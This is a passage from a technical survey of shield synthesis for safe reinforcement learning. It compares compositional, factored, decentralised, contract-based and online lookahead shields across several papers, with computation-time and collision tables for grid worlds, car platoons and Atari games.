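Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, split the model by location instead of by property. Each submodel contains a block of states, such as one quadrant of a grid, plus every state the agent can enter from there in one step. These border states have no exits in the submodel, because the neighbouring submodel covers what happens next. If a second robot is also moving, each submodel covers one quadrant for the agent and one for that robot, which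 makes 16 submodels.

The program computes a shield for each submodel separately. At run time, all submodels receive the same sequence of observations and actions, and each tracks which states in its block the agent could be in. The combined shield allows an action only if every local shield allows it.

Carr and colleagues prove that no run permitted by the combined shield enters an unsafe state. They do not prove that the shield always permits an action, and their method has no repair step. For example, if the agent could be in either of two cells in different quadrants, and only "left" is safe in one and only "right" in the other, each local shield permits an action but their intersection is empty.

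Borders can cause the same problem. Suppose the first cell across a border is a slope from which every action slides into a trap. The slope isn't on the list of unsafe states, so the first quadrant's shield lets the agent step onto it, and the second quadrant's shield then has no safe action to allow. Fixing this would require marking the slope as unsafe and solving the first quadrant again. Carr and colleagues extend a submodel's starting states to include those where the agent can enter it, but their theorem does not require that the agent can win from those states.

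The specification also requires the agent to reach a goal. If the goal lies in another quadrant, the submodel uses the border towards that quadrant as an intermediate goal. The theorem covers only the avoidance of unsafe states, so the handling of goals has no proof.

They tested the method on four kinds of grid world, using the same software with and without the split and a limit of 100,000 seconds:

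| Grid world | States, undivided | Time (s) | States, split | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle, size 6 | 37 | 1 | 26 | 2 |
| Obstacle, size 10 | 101 | 598 | 50 | 55 |
| Obstacle, size 16 | 257 | 6,314 | 101 | 1,504 |
| Obstacle, size 20 | 401 | timeout | 145 | 1,605 |
| Refuel, size 10 | 1,201 | 816 | 651 | 150 |
| Refuel, size 16 | 4,609 | timeout | 1,235 | 860 |
| Evade, size 8 | 10,368 | 1,510 | 2,501 | 213 |
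| Evade, size 16 | timeout | timeout | 14,501 | 9,601 |
| Intercept, size 10 | 9,690 | 1,861 | 4,705 | 450 |
| Intercept, size 16 | 49,235 | timeout | 10,032 | 4,601 |

The sizes in the "split" column appear to be for a single submodel. For the obstacle worlds, they match a quadrant plus a border two cells wide, the farthest the agent can slip in one step. On the larger models that both methods finished, the split method was about 4 to 11 times as fast as the unsplit one.

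Carr and colleagues say that splitting makes it possible to solve models two orders of magnitude larger, but the gain in their state counts is much smaller. For each kind of grid world, the largest model solved by splitting has 1.6 to 5 times as many states as the largest solved whole, counting only models whose total size is known. The biggest "Evade" world might raise that figure, but its total size is unknown because the undivided method timed out while building the model.

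In the learning experiments, agents without a shield committed 3,153 violations during training, and agents with either kind of shield committed none. The split shield made training somewhat harder. The agent succeeded in 75% of its training runs with the split shield and 90% with the undivided one, though after training it reached 95% with either. Carr and colleagues explain that the local shields are less effective at steering the agent to its goal.

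They chose all the splits by hand to match the symmetry of the grids. For less regular models, they suggest an algorithm that cuts the transition graph where few transitions cross. Fewer crossings mean fewer dependencies between submodels, which makes the shield less restrictive.

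## Shields for several agents

A centralised shield treats the whole team as one player. It checks joint actions against the states of all the agents, so each mask covers every combination of the agents' actions. Four robots on the 9 × 9 grid, each of which can move in four directions or stay put, have $81^4$, or about 43 million, joint positions. Each position has $5^4 = 625$ joint actions, giving about $2.7 \times 10^{10}$ pairs. At one bit per pair, the masks take 3.4 GB. Each further robot multiplies this by 81 × 5 = 405, so five robots need 1.4 TB.

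A shield that stores only the winning region needs one bit per joint position, or 5.4 MB for four robots. But an explicit-state solver still has to go through the pairs of joint positions and joint actions to find that region. At 100 million pairs a second, one pass takes four and a half minutes for four robots, 30 hours for five and 1.4 years for six.

At run time, a centralised shield also requires each robot to report its state to one place at every step and wait to receive its allowed actions. Decentralised shields can avoid this by giving each agent its own shield, which checks only that agent's action. A method can reduce the computation needed for synthesis without decentralising execution, and vice versa. Names such as "factored", "distributed" and "compositional" don't make clear which of the two benefits a method provides.

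### What separate masks give up

*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives a minimal example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe. A centralised shield allows the other three joint actions. If each agent's mask has to be safe whatever the other agent does, neither agent may play 1, and only (0,0) remains. The team then cannot play (1,0), even if it has the highest reward. If agent 2 commits to always playing 0, agent 1's mask can contain both actions, and (1,0) is available again.

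However, the promise rules out (0,1), which is also safe. Separate masks that allow both (1,0) and (0,1) must both contain 1, so they also allow the unsafe (1,1). In general, separate masks allow every combination of their individual actions, and this "rectangle" of joint actions has to be safe as a whole. This example has two largest safe rectangles, {0,1} × {0} and {0} × {0,1}, so someone has to decide in advance which agent is restricted to 0.

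### Shields for parts of the space

The first shields for multi-agent reinforcement learning were centralised. The shield in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) replaced each unsafe joint action with a safe one that changed as few agents' actions as possible. On the paper's four grid maps, synthesis failed with more than two agents.

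Their alternative is the factored shield. They divide the map into blocks, for example of 3 × 3 cells, and compute one shield per block. Each shield monitors the agents currently in its block. To cross a border, an agent sends a "leave" request to its current block's shield and a "join" request to the next block's shield. It moves only if both accept, and otherwise stays where it is.

Each block's game has to allow for this refusal. If a robot asks to leave a cell, the shield can't let another robot into that cell in the same step, because the neighbouring shield may refuse the first robot entry. This rule keeps the combination safe, but it relies on a safe default action, "stay", which is available to a robot on a grid but not to a moving car. The shields that Carr and colleagues compute for blocks of a single agent's world have no such rule at the borders.

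The size of a block's game depends on the block and on how many agents it may hold, but not on the size of the map. A 5 × 5 block that may hold four agents has at most $26^4 = 456{,}976$ combinations of positions, counting "outside" as a position. If a block may hold many agents at once, its game is as hard to solve as a centralised one.

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues synthesised all their shields within two minutes on a computer with 16 GB of memory. With two agents, they could compare the two kinds. The figures are averages after training:

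| Map | Shortest possible route | Steps, centralised | Steps, factored | Collisions without a shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 5 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 0.4 |
| Pentagon | 10 | 12.1 | 13.2 | 0.2 |
| SUNY | 10 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 0.3 |
| MIT | 18 | 28.4 | 30.0 | 0.9 |

No collisions occurred with either kind of shield. Agents took more steps with factored shields, at least partly because they had to wait at borders. With four agents, where a centralised shield was infeasible, the factored shields again prevented every collision over 20,000 training episodes. Without them, the agents collided 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in the other.

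Factored shields take less computation to synthesise, but their execution isn't decentralised, because the program that runs them assigns every agent to a shield at each step, collects the requests and reconciles the answers. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also chose the blocks by hand.

### Separate masks from a centralised shield

With the algorithm in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022), agents need no communication once training starts. The algorithm takes a finished centralised shield as its input, so it can't handle a team whose centralised game is too large to solve.

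For each state of the shield and each observation, the algorithm builds a safe rectangle greedily:

1. It picks one safe joint action, which gives every agent a mask with a single action.
2. It takes another action of one agent and lists the new joint actions that this would create in combination with the other agents' current masks.
3. It adds the action if all of these are safe and every agent could still work out the shield's next state from what it will observe. Otherwise it rejects the action.
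4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every action of every agent.

In the two-agent example, suppose the algorithm starts from (0,0) and tries agent 1 first. Adding 1 to agent 1's mask allows only one new joint action, (1,0), which is safe. Adding 1 to agent 2's mask would then allow (1,1), which is unsafe, so the algorithm rejects it. Agent 1 gets what Melcer and colleagues call the right of way. The method does better than masks that must be safe whatever the other agent does, because it keeps one of the two coordinated actions. However, the order in which it tries the agents determines which one it keeps, regardless of reward.

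The condition in step 3 about the next state matters when the shield has memory. Suppose several agents each control a valve and can see the flow through every valve but not the other agents' valve settings. If an open valve sometimes passes no water, an agent that sees no flow through another agent's valve can't tell whether it is open. If the shield's next state depends on that setting, the agent doesn't know which mask to use.

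Melcer and colleagues prove that the resulting shields enforce the same specification as the centralised one and always leave each agent at least one action. If the centralised shield consists of unambiguous rectangles, the resulting shields allow every action that it allows. Otherwise, the shields depend on the order of the trials, and Melcer and colleagues don't claim that they are the most permissive possible. Melcer (2024) reports in a poster that the shields prevented all collisions in grid worlds, including a task in which agents have momentum, while training without a shield led to thousands of collisions.

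Separate masks do save storage. For the four robots, they take 4 × 5 = 20 bits per joint position instead of the joint table's 625, which cuts the total from 3.4 GB to 108 MB. In their tests, Melcer and colleagues also shrank the centralised game by tracking only the agents' positions relative to each other. On the 9 × 9 grid, this leaves $(9^n - 8^n)^2$ configurations of $n$ robots. For two robots, that is 289 instead of 6,561, a 23-fold reduction, but for four it is about 6.1 million instead of 43 million, only a 7-fold reduction.

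### Agents that see different things

The 2022 method requires all agents to observe the same safety-relevant information. Without that assumption, finding decentralised shields is undecidable in general. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) therefore uses an algorithm that always stops but sometimes reports failure even though a shield may exist.

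One of their examples shows why choosing a rectangle for each state separately isn't enough. In state A two agents must choose the same action, and in state B they must choose opposite ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If agent 1 always plays 0, agent 2 has to play 0 in A and 1 in B, which it can't do without knowing the state. If agent 2 always plays 0, agent 1 can play 0 in A and 1 in B, so both states are safe. The number of ways to choose one rectangle per state grows exponentially with the number of states, so they encode the choice as a Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver. The formula requires that, for every observation, an agent has at least one action that is allowed in all the states consistent with that observation. This method, too, begins with a centralised shield.

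Memory can help where current observations are not enough. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) describes two blind robots that have to pass each other on a small grid. Their observations never change, so a mask based only on the current observation allows the same actions at every step. The robots can still pass safely if they follow an agreed sequence of positions and count the steps.

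In their method, the user writes such a plan in a small formal language, which also has conditions and loops. A program turns the plan into a centralised shield and then into one shield per agent. Each local shield tracks every state the centralised shield could be in, given what its agent has seen. A state of this centralised shield already contains a set of environment states, so a local shield works with sets of sets, and the bound on its size is doubly exponential in the number of environment states.

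The tests stay small, with two or three agents on grids from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5. The hardest published case has three agents on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, which leaves seven free cells. The agents pick at random among the allowed actions:

| Shield | Sight radius | Collision | Shield failure | All reach targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 96.9% | – | 3.1% |
| Strict | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
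| Permissive | 1 | 0% | 41.4% | 25.6% |
| Strict | 2 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Permissive | 2 | 0% | 2.2% | 53.3% |

A shield fails when it can't give an agent any set of actions that is guaranteed safe. With the permissive shield and a sight radius of 1, there were no collisions, but the shield failed in 41% of runs, so this result is weaker than it looks. The strict shield never fails, mainly because it often makes the agents stand still.

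### Shields that merge when agents meet

Factored shields have fixed borders, and agents lose time there even when they could cross safely. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) attaches shields to groups of agents instead of fixed blocks. At each step, the program groups agents that are close together. It computes a joint shield for each new group and returns to smaller shields when agents move apart. A group that hasn't changed keeps its shield until that shield expires. Each shield covers only the next $k$ steps so that the program can compute it fast enough during operation.

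The saving depends on where the agents are. If twelve robots on the 9 × 9 grid all keep apart, they need twelve games with 81 positions each. If they meet in pairs, they need six games with 6,561 positions each. If all twelve gather, the shields merge into a centralised one with $81^{12}$, or about $8 \times 10^{22}$, joint positions, minus those the short lookahead excludes. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this worst case but do not analyse how computing time grows.

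On grid maps with four agents, both dynamic and factored shields prevented all collisions, and the agents with dynamic shields needed fewer steps. The larger tests used particles that move with momentum through an unbounded plane, so it was impossible to compute block shields for the whole space in advance. With known dynamics and an added "brake" action, shielded agents had no collisions in groups of 4, 8 or 12. In one task with 12 agents, a learning algorithm with a collision penalty but no shield averaged 38 collisions in testing.

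Control barrier functions, a rival method, also had no collisions in any of these tests. A barrier function is a formula over the continuous state, and the controller must keep its value on the safe side of a threshold. With 12 agents, this method's average reward was slightly lower than that of dynamic shielding, but the difference was within the spread between runs. These results show that shielding can perform about as well as a method made for continuous motion, but they do not show that it is safer.

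When Xiao and colleagues removed the brake and had a neural network learn the dynamics, the agents no longer avoided every collision. The share of steps without a collision stayed above 90% and fell by no more than 5% as the number of agents rose from four to eight. This is better than the baselines but can still mean many collisions.

Their paper includes a safety proof, but Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024) object in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* that a $k$-step lookahead doesn't guarantee safety for ever. In the braking game, for example, a one-step lookahead would not detect that the state with distance 2 and speed 3 is already lost. The proof covers each shield only until it expires and doesn't show that the next one will find a safe action.

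### Promises in a fixed order

Brorholt and colleagues aim to keep the games small during synthesis and avoid communication afterwards. They compute each agent's shield using only the variables that the agent observes. A local state counts as safe only if every full state that matches it is safe. If such a shield exists for every agent, the shields together keep the whole system safe.

Local shields, which each protect one agent, often don't exist. For example, in a platoon of cars driving in a line, each controlled car sees its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the distance between them. Every distance must stay between 0 and 200 metres. A car in the middle can keep its distance from the car ahead but can't stop the car behind from hitting it. After a collision, neither damaged car can be controlled as it comes to a standstill, so the struck car can no longer guarantee its distance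 to the car ahead. From the start, therefore, no local shield can guarantee that the middle car stays within the limits, even if it also sees the car behind.

Human drivers deal with this by trusting the driver behind. The formal version is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which one component is safe on the assumption that others keep promises that their designers prove too. Brorholt and colleagues number the agents and apply the following rule:

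1. Agent 1 gets a shield that keeps its promise with no assumptions about the others.
2. For agent $i$, the solver removes from the model every behaviour that would break the promises of agents 1 to $i-1$. It then computes a shield that keeps agent $i$'s promise in what remains.
3. If all the shields exist and the promises together imply the safety specification, the system is safe.

In the platoon, agent 1 is the car at the back, so no other car can hit it from behind. Agent 1 guarantees that it will not hit the second car. The second car's model then no longer includes a collision from behind, so a local shield exists for that car. The same argument applies to each car in turn, up to the front.

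The fixed order prevents circular reasoning and determines which agent must give way. In the two-agent example, if both agents promised that (1,1) never happens and each could rely on the other's promise, the solver would remove (1,1) from both models. Both masks would then allow action 1, so the agents could play (1,1). Under the fixed order, agent 1 cannot rely on agent 2's promise and must play 0. Agent 2 can then play either action because it may rely on agent 1's promise.

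Solving the game for one follower at a time greatly reduces the number of combinations of speeds and distances. Speeds run from −10 to 20 m/s in steps of 2. With distances in whole metres, one follower's game has about 51,000 combinations, while a joint game has about 162 million for three cars and about $5 \times 10^{32}$ for ten.

| Shield | Allowed distance | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised, 3 cars | up to 200 m | stopped after 12 hours, under 3% done |
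| Centralised, 3 cars | up to 50 m | 78 minutes |
| One follower | up to 50 m | 3 seconds |
| One follower | up to 200 m | 6.5 seconds |

All followers have the same model, so the shield synthesised in 6.5 seconds serves all nine controlled cars in a platoon of ten. A longer platoon would take no more synthesis time. The centralised shield for just three cars would have taken more than 400 hours if synthesis had continued at a steady pace.

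The second case study shows that the method also works when the agents don't form a simple line. Ten chemical production units pass liquid to each other and to two consumers. Each unit controls its inflows but not its outflows, and it observes only its own tank level and a clock. There are $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion, joint actions. No tank may overflow, and the two units that supply the consumers must never run dry. One of these two units can't guarantee that alone, because its outside supplier can't meet the demand if the other units are empty. Brorholt and colleagues therefore required every unit to guarantee that it won't run dry, starting with those that depend on no other unit. Two types of shield covered all ten units, and computing them took less than a second.

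These promises keep the games small, but they are stricter than the original specification, which lets eight of the tanks run dry. Someone also has to find suitable promises. Brorholt and colleagues wrote theirs by hand and call finding them an art. The method also requires ordering the agents so that none relies on a later one.

In tests, the shielded ten-car platoon had no safety violations. Its best learned policy scored 26,435 on the summed distances between cars, where lower is better. The best policy without a shield scored 16,854, but its cars drove very close together and risked crashing. A centralised learner under the same decentralised shields barely improved on random driving, so decentralising the learning also mattered.

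### Contracts that certify all promises together

Sometimes two agents need to rely on each other, and no order works. Adalat and colleagues allow this by checking all the promises together. In their method a contract is a list with one promise per agent, each written in temporal logic. A program translates the promises into safety automata and accepts, or certifies, the contract if it passes two tests:

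- The promises together imply the safety specification.
- From the initial state, separate masks can keep every automaton out of its error states.

For the second test, the solver builds a product game whose states are

$$(s, q_1, \dots, q_n),$$

where $s$ is the full state of the environment and $q_i$ is the state of agent $i$'s automaton. It starts with all states and repeatedly removes those in which a promise is already broken or in which no non-empty rectangle of joint actions is certain to lead to a remaining state. If the initial state survives, the solver selects a largest suitable rectangle in each surviving state and gives each agent its side of that rectangle as a mask.

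The circular failure in the two-agent example can't happen here, because the solver checks every joint action in the rectangle against the full model. It would reject {0,1} × {0,1} because that rectangle contains (1,1). With the promise "agent 2 always plays 0", it can select {0,1} × {0}. Adalat and colleagues prove that any run that follows the masks keeps all the promises and therefore satisfies the specification.

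This gives decentralised execution if each agent can also compute its own mask from the name of the active contract and its own observations. It doesn't reduce the computation needed for synthesis. The smallest possible rectangle has one action per agent, so a state survives exactly when some joint action is certain to lead to another surviving state. A centralised shield uses the same test, but here the solver applies it to the full environment state combined with all the local automata. If each of the four robots made a promise with a three-state automaton, the 43 million joint positions would grow to as many as 3.5 billion product states. The solver may have to repeat the computation for every candidate contract.

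The method adds a way to choose contracts based on reward. Before training, the program tries many contracts and keeps the certified ones in a library. During training, it uses one contract for a block of episodes, records the team's reward and tends to return to contracts that did well. It switches only between episodes, so every episode runs under a single certified contract. The team can reach the best safe behaviour only if some contract in the library allows it.

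Adalat and colleagues tested six cooperative environments. In three of them, masks that had to be safe whatever the teammates did could not enforce the specification at all:

| Environment | Agents and setting | Contracts considered | Certified | Masks without promises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | 2 followers behind a lead car | 12,001 | 22 | exist |
| Flatland | 2 trains, 7 × 3 grid | 4,097 | 337 | exist |
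| Level-Based Foraging | 2 agents, 5 × 5 grid | 4,097 | 390 | exist |
| Connector | 2 agents, 5 × 5 grid | 4,097 | 81 | none |
| RWARE | 2 warehouse robots | 1,369 | 16 | none |
| Pressure Plate | 3 agents, 7 × 4 grid | 2 | 1 | none |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs to the goal, and the runner must always have a way back. A mask that must be safe whatever the door holders do can't let the runner through, because they might step off. Adalat and colleagues had to give the ordinary shields a stricter rule that keeps the runner out of the doors, which makes the task impossible. If each holder promises to stay on its plate, the runner can go through. In Connector, an agent's reserved route must stay clear, but the agent cannot remove a teammate from it. In RWARE, a robot that blocks a loaded one has to move in step with it.

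For RWARE, none of the 16 certified contracts required more than the safety specification. Choosing the robots' masks together was enough, without making each one safe against every possible teammate.

Where ordinary decentralised shields existed, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and came close to a shielded learner with central control. Each setting was run three times. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, between 0.5 and 1.1 hours, but these times exclude building the library, the step that grows with the team.

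A large number of contracts does not imply a large problem. Contracts are combinations of short formulas, built from statements that Adalat and colleagues defined for each environment, such as "this robot yields in the queue". Pressure Plate, the only environment with three learning agents, had just two candidate contracts. The car platoon allows a direct comparison with the ordered method. Adalat and colleagues used three cars, speeds from 0 to 2 and distances below 20, which gives about 2,900 combinations of even-numbered speeds and whole-number distances, not counting the states of the automata. Brorholt and colleagues' ten-car platoon has about $5 \times 10^{32}$ combinations, and they could shield it because their solver handled only two cars at a time.

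## Computing the shield during operation and looking only a few steps ahead

Most of the shields described so far are computed in full before the agent starts, with a mask for every state, including many that the agent never visits. A program can instead compute masks while the agent is running, and only for states the agent can soon reach. The size of the whole game then matters much less than the number of states reachable within the next few steps. The shields of Xiao and colleagues, which merge when agents meet, also work this way. With this approach, however, the program has to finish computing before each decision, and the shield guarantees safety only as far as the program looks ahead.

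### Online shielding

*Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) builds on the fact that many agents don't make a decision at every step. A service robot in a corridor, for example, has nothing to decide until it reaches the end. While the robot is in the corridor, the paper's program computes the risks of the choices at the next crossing.

The agent shares a map with other moving agents. At certain places, the decision points, it picks a task, which is a route to another decision point. The others pick their routes at random with known probabilities. Together these rules define a Markov decision process, but the program never builds all of it. Each time the agent leaves a decision point, the program does the following:

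1. It starts from the current positions and follows every route the other agents might take until the agent arrives at its next decision point. This gives a set of possible situations on arrival.
2. From each situation it adds everything that can happen in the next $h$ steps.
3. For each task available on arrival, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a violation within this horizon.
4. It blocks tasks that are much riskier than the safest one, which always stays available.

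Every state in this partial model also records how many steps have passed, so the model has no loops. The program can therefore work backwards from the horizon and compute each state's risk only once.

The risk in step 3 is an average over the possible situations on arrival, which can be misleading. Suppose the agent will soon choose between two corridors, and another robot is equally likely to enter either. Both corridors then have the same risk, and the shield allows both. Once the other robot has turned left, only the left corridor is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues therefore update the shield after another agent's decision if there is time. The update takes little computation because the probabilities in the model haven't changed, so the program can move the initial state to the current situation and reuse the risks it has already computed. Tasks with no risk need no update, since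 they were safe whatever the other agents decided.

### Computing times in Snake

The test was a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each snake collects apples of its own colour and must not run into itself or its opponent. The decision points are the crossings of a maze. A state records the head and tail of each snake and the crossings its body covers. The model checker Storm computed the risks on a laptop-class processor with 16 GB of memory. For each horizon from 10 to 29 and for snakes of length 10 and 15, Könighofer and colleagues timed 200 computations:

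| Horizon | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| up to 17 | under 1 s | under 1 s |
| 20 | under 1 s | about 3 s |
| close to 30 | over 10 s | minutes |

The time grows exponentially with the horizon. The experiments include no measured model sizes, but a later article, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, gives an upper bound proportional to

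$$h \cdot l^{\,n_a} \cdot l^{\,n_e},$$

where $l$ is the length of the snakes, and $n_a$ and $n_e$ are the numbers of crossings that the agent and its opponent can reach within the horizon. If each snake can reach three crossings, going from length 10 to length 15 multiplies this bound by about 11. The measured times hardly changed, so the real models probably grow much more slowly than the bound.

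For comparison, Jansen and colleagues needed five and a half hours and about 270,000 calls to Storm to compute the shield for their largest Pac-Man maze in advance. Online shielding saves time by skipping states that never occur, but a long training run can cancel this saving. The deep reinforcement learning agents in the 2022 experiments trained for 270,000 steps. If every step had needed its own computation, the total would have been about the same as for the Pac-Man maze.

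With a shield horizon of 15, a simple learning agent never lost a game through a collision during training. It then won 96 of 100 games with the shield still active, compared with 54 for an agent trained without one.

The shield has to keep running after training, so its computations take time for as long as the agent operates. In one of the 2022 experiments by Könighofer and colleagues, each trained agent played 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield won 870, while the one trained with a shield won only 698 because it had never experienced the collisions that the shield prevented. With the shield switched on, they won 913 and 906 games, respectively.

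That time also has no upper limit, so the agent may reach a crossing before its mask is ready. Könighofer and colleagues recommend the method only where the agent can safely wait, as a robot in a factory often can. They expect it to fail if every state is a decision point, because there would be almost no time between decisions and the partial models would become too large.

### Searching with a simulator

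Online shielding needs a model with probabilities. Giacobbe and Kroening (2021), in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, need only a simulator. Atari 2600 games run in an emulator, and nobody has a usable model of their rules, but a program can try out moves in the emulator and then return to an earlier state. Their shield looks $H$ steps ahead:

1. It lets the agent's own policy play $H$ steps in the emulator. If nothing unsafe happens, the agent may take its action.
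2. Otherwise it returns to the current state and tries other sequences of actions. Among the actions that begin at least one safe sequence of $H$ steps, it chooses the one the agent rates highest.
3. If no safe sequence exists, it falls back on the agent's original policy.

One safe sequence is enough because these games are deterministic once they have started. If an opponent or chance were involved, the shield would need a safe reply to everything that could happen, as in a safety game. Determinism also limits the harm the fallback can do, because if there is no safe sequence of $H$ steps, a violation within $H$ steps is certain and the agent's choice can only affect when it happens.

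With $n$ actions, there are up to $n^H$ sequences of $H$ steps. Atari games have up to 18 actions, which gives 5,832 sequences for three steps, 1,889,568 for five and about 3.6 trillion for ten. But most states are far from danger, so the agent's own policy usually passes the test on the first attempt. The shield also stores unsafe sequences from one step to the next.

Giacobbe and Kroening wrote 43 safety properties for about 30 games and tested agents from 30 starting states per game. Every unshielded agent violated 24 of the properties. They call a property shallow if, before any violation, there was a state at most ten frames earlier from which the agent could still have stayed safe. Three examples show how much the properties differ:

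| Game | Property | When it is too late | With $H = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault | the gun must not overheat | after the last shot | no violations |
| Double Dunk | the player must stay on the court | a few frames before | no violations |
| Bowling | the ball must hit a pin | hundreds of frames before | horizon far too short |

These results are for agents trained with two standard algorithms, DQN and IQN. Looking three steps ahead was enough to make the agents satisfy all the simple properties they had violated. The five-step shield also helped with some harder properties that the agents had already satisfied in most runs. But with or without the shield, the DQN agent violated 26 of the 43 properties in every run, and the IQN agent violated 21.

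### Dead ends beyond the horizon

An agent can be safe for the next $H$ steps and still be unable to avoid a violation at step $H+1$. The braking game shows this if the top speed is 6 instead of 3 and the distances are longer. The shield looks three steps ahead, and the car ahead is standing still:

| Step | Action | Speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| now | – | 6 | 15 |
| 1 | keep speed | 6 | 9 |
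| 2 | brake | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | brake | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | brake | 3 | crash |

Nothing goes wrong in the first three steps, so the shield allows the car to keep its speed. One step later, at distance 9, no safe sequence of three steps is left, so the mask is empty. A shield computed from the full winning region would have made the car brake at distance 15, which is just enough to stop.

A limited lookahead can still guarantee safety forever if every sequence must end in a set of states where the agent is known to be able to stay safe. In the braking game, this set could contain all states where the car is stationary. If the shield later finds no new sequence, the car completes the last one it found and then remains stopped. In games with an opponent, the agent needs a plan that reaches the safe set whatever the opponent does.

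This condition can make the shield very strict. With three steps of lookahead, the car could never exceed speed 2, even on an empty road, because it must be able to stop within the horizon. A larger safe set or a longer horizon would allow higher speeds. Könighofer and colleagues describe a related method for continuous systems, model predictive shielding, which checks whether a backup policy could bring the system into a safe set within $k$ steps. If not, the backup policy takes over, which interferes more than a mask does.

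The guarantee also holds if the environment can force a violation within $k$ steps from every lost state. A lookahead of $k+1$ steps, one for the action and $k$ for what follows, then detects every action that leads to a lost state. In the braking game with top speed $V$, a lost car can crash within $V-1$ steps, so looking $V$ steps ahead gives exactly the same masks as the full winning region. For shallow properties in Atari games, about ten frames are enough for the same reason. The number of passes in the backward loop gives $k$ exactly, but running that loop means solving the whole game, so in practice the bound has to come from knowledge of the system, such as a car's braking distance.

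In models with chance, a short horizon hides risks that arise later. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, varied the horizon of a shield that allows up to 5% risk per action. In their "crossroads" model, the agent chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other pays more but the agent may slip off it. In "gravity", the agent earns rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows how often the trained agent's runs were unsafe:

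| Horizon | Crossroads, unsafe | Gravity, unsafe | Gravity, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.6 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.2 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.6 |
| 100 | 0% | 4.0% | 8.3 |
| 200 | 0% | 1.5% | 1.2 |

On the crossroads, most of the risk presumably lies near the end of the road, since a 40% risk spread evenly along it would exceed the 5% limit after about ten steps. A 75-step horizon doesn't reach that risk from the only point where the agent has a choice. In gravity, the risk is spread out, and each increase in the horizon makes the agent safer but reduces its reward. Long horizons are feasible here because the two models have only 202 and 2,000 states. In Snake, a horizon of 30 already took minutes.

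### Exploring forward without a horizon

A solver can also start at the initial state and explore forward without stopping at a horizon. This is called on-the-fly game solving. Cassez, David and colleagues, in *Efficient On-the-fly Algorithms for the Analysis of Timed Games*, adapt an algorithm by Liu and Smolka for games in which a player tries to reach a goal. For safety games they swap the players' roles, so the environment's goal is to reach an error. The solver keeps a list of moves to examine:

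1. It puts all moves from the initial state on the list.
2. It takes a move from the list. If the move leads to a new state, the solver records that state and adds its moves to the list.
3. When a state turns out to be lost, the solver puts the moves that lead to it back on the list and checks again whether the states they come from are lost too.
4. It stops when the initial state is lost or the list is empty.

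Each move enters the list at most twice, so with counters like those of the backward algorithm, the total work is linear in the size of the explored game.

In the original braking game, with top speed 3, the state with distance 2 and speed 3 is lost. If the game starts there and the solver first examines the moves in which the car ahead stands still, it finds that braking leads to distance 0 and speed 2. It marks that state as lost, returns to the initial state and marks it as lost too, after visiting only two of the game's 32 non-crash states.

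Such an early stop is possible only when the initial state is lost, which means that no shield exists. If the system can win, the solver has to empty the list, and by then it has visited every reachable state and determined exactly which ones are lost. The shield's masks are therefore as permissive as those from the full winning region, and the guarantee has no time limit. Compared with a backward loop over all states, the solver skips only the unreachable ones, which make up 158 of the 243 combinations for one robot in the grid with bombs from the first section.

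Cassez and colleagues developed the method mainly for timed games, in which clocks run continuously and rules can refer to them, as in "the valve may open once the clock reaches 2". Such games have infinitely many states, so the solver groups them into zones, which are sets of clock values defined by bounds on the clocks and on their differences. One part of a zone may be lost while another is not, so the solver records which part it has already decided and passes changes back to the zones that lead to that zone.

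The tool UPPAAL TIGA implements this algorithm. Behrmann, Cougnard and colleagues (2007) report in *UPPAAL-Tiga* that it was over 1,000 times as fast as the 2005 prototype on large examples and used about a hundredth of the memory. They attribute this to integration into UPPAAL 4.0 and better operations on zones. The tool stores strategies as graphs that combine BDDs for the discrete part of the state with similar diagrams for the clocks. Its applications include climate control in pig and poultry stables. The related tool UPPAAL Stratego is closer to shielding, since it computes permissive safe strategies and then optimises them by learning.

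### Updating a shield when obstacles appear

Online shielding can handle a changed map with little extra work because it builds a new partial model for each decision. A shield computed in advance may become unsafe when a new obstacle appears. Corsi and colleagues designed a method for this case that combines shields prepared for single obstacles.

In their experiment, a robot sees only a square region around itself. The coarsest grid divides this region into 20 × 20 position cells. Each of them may contain an obstacle, so the program prepares 400 shields. The grid also covers the robot's heading and a border around the visible region, which gives roughly 14,000 cells at the coarsest resolution and 59,000 at the finest. These are the times for the work done in advance:

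| Cell width (position, angle) | Computing transitions | Computing shields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
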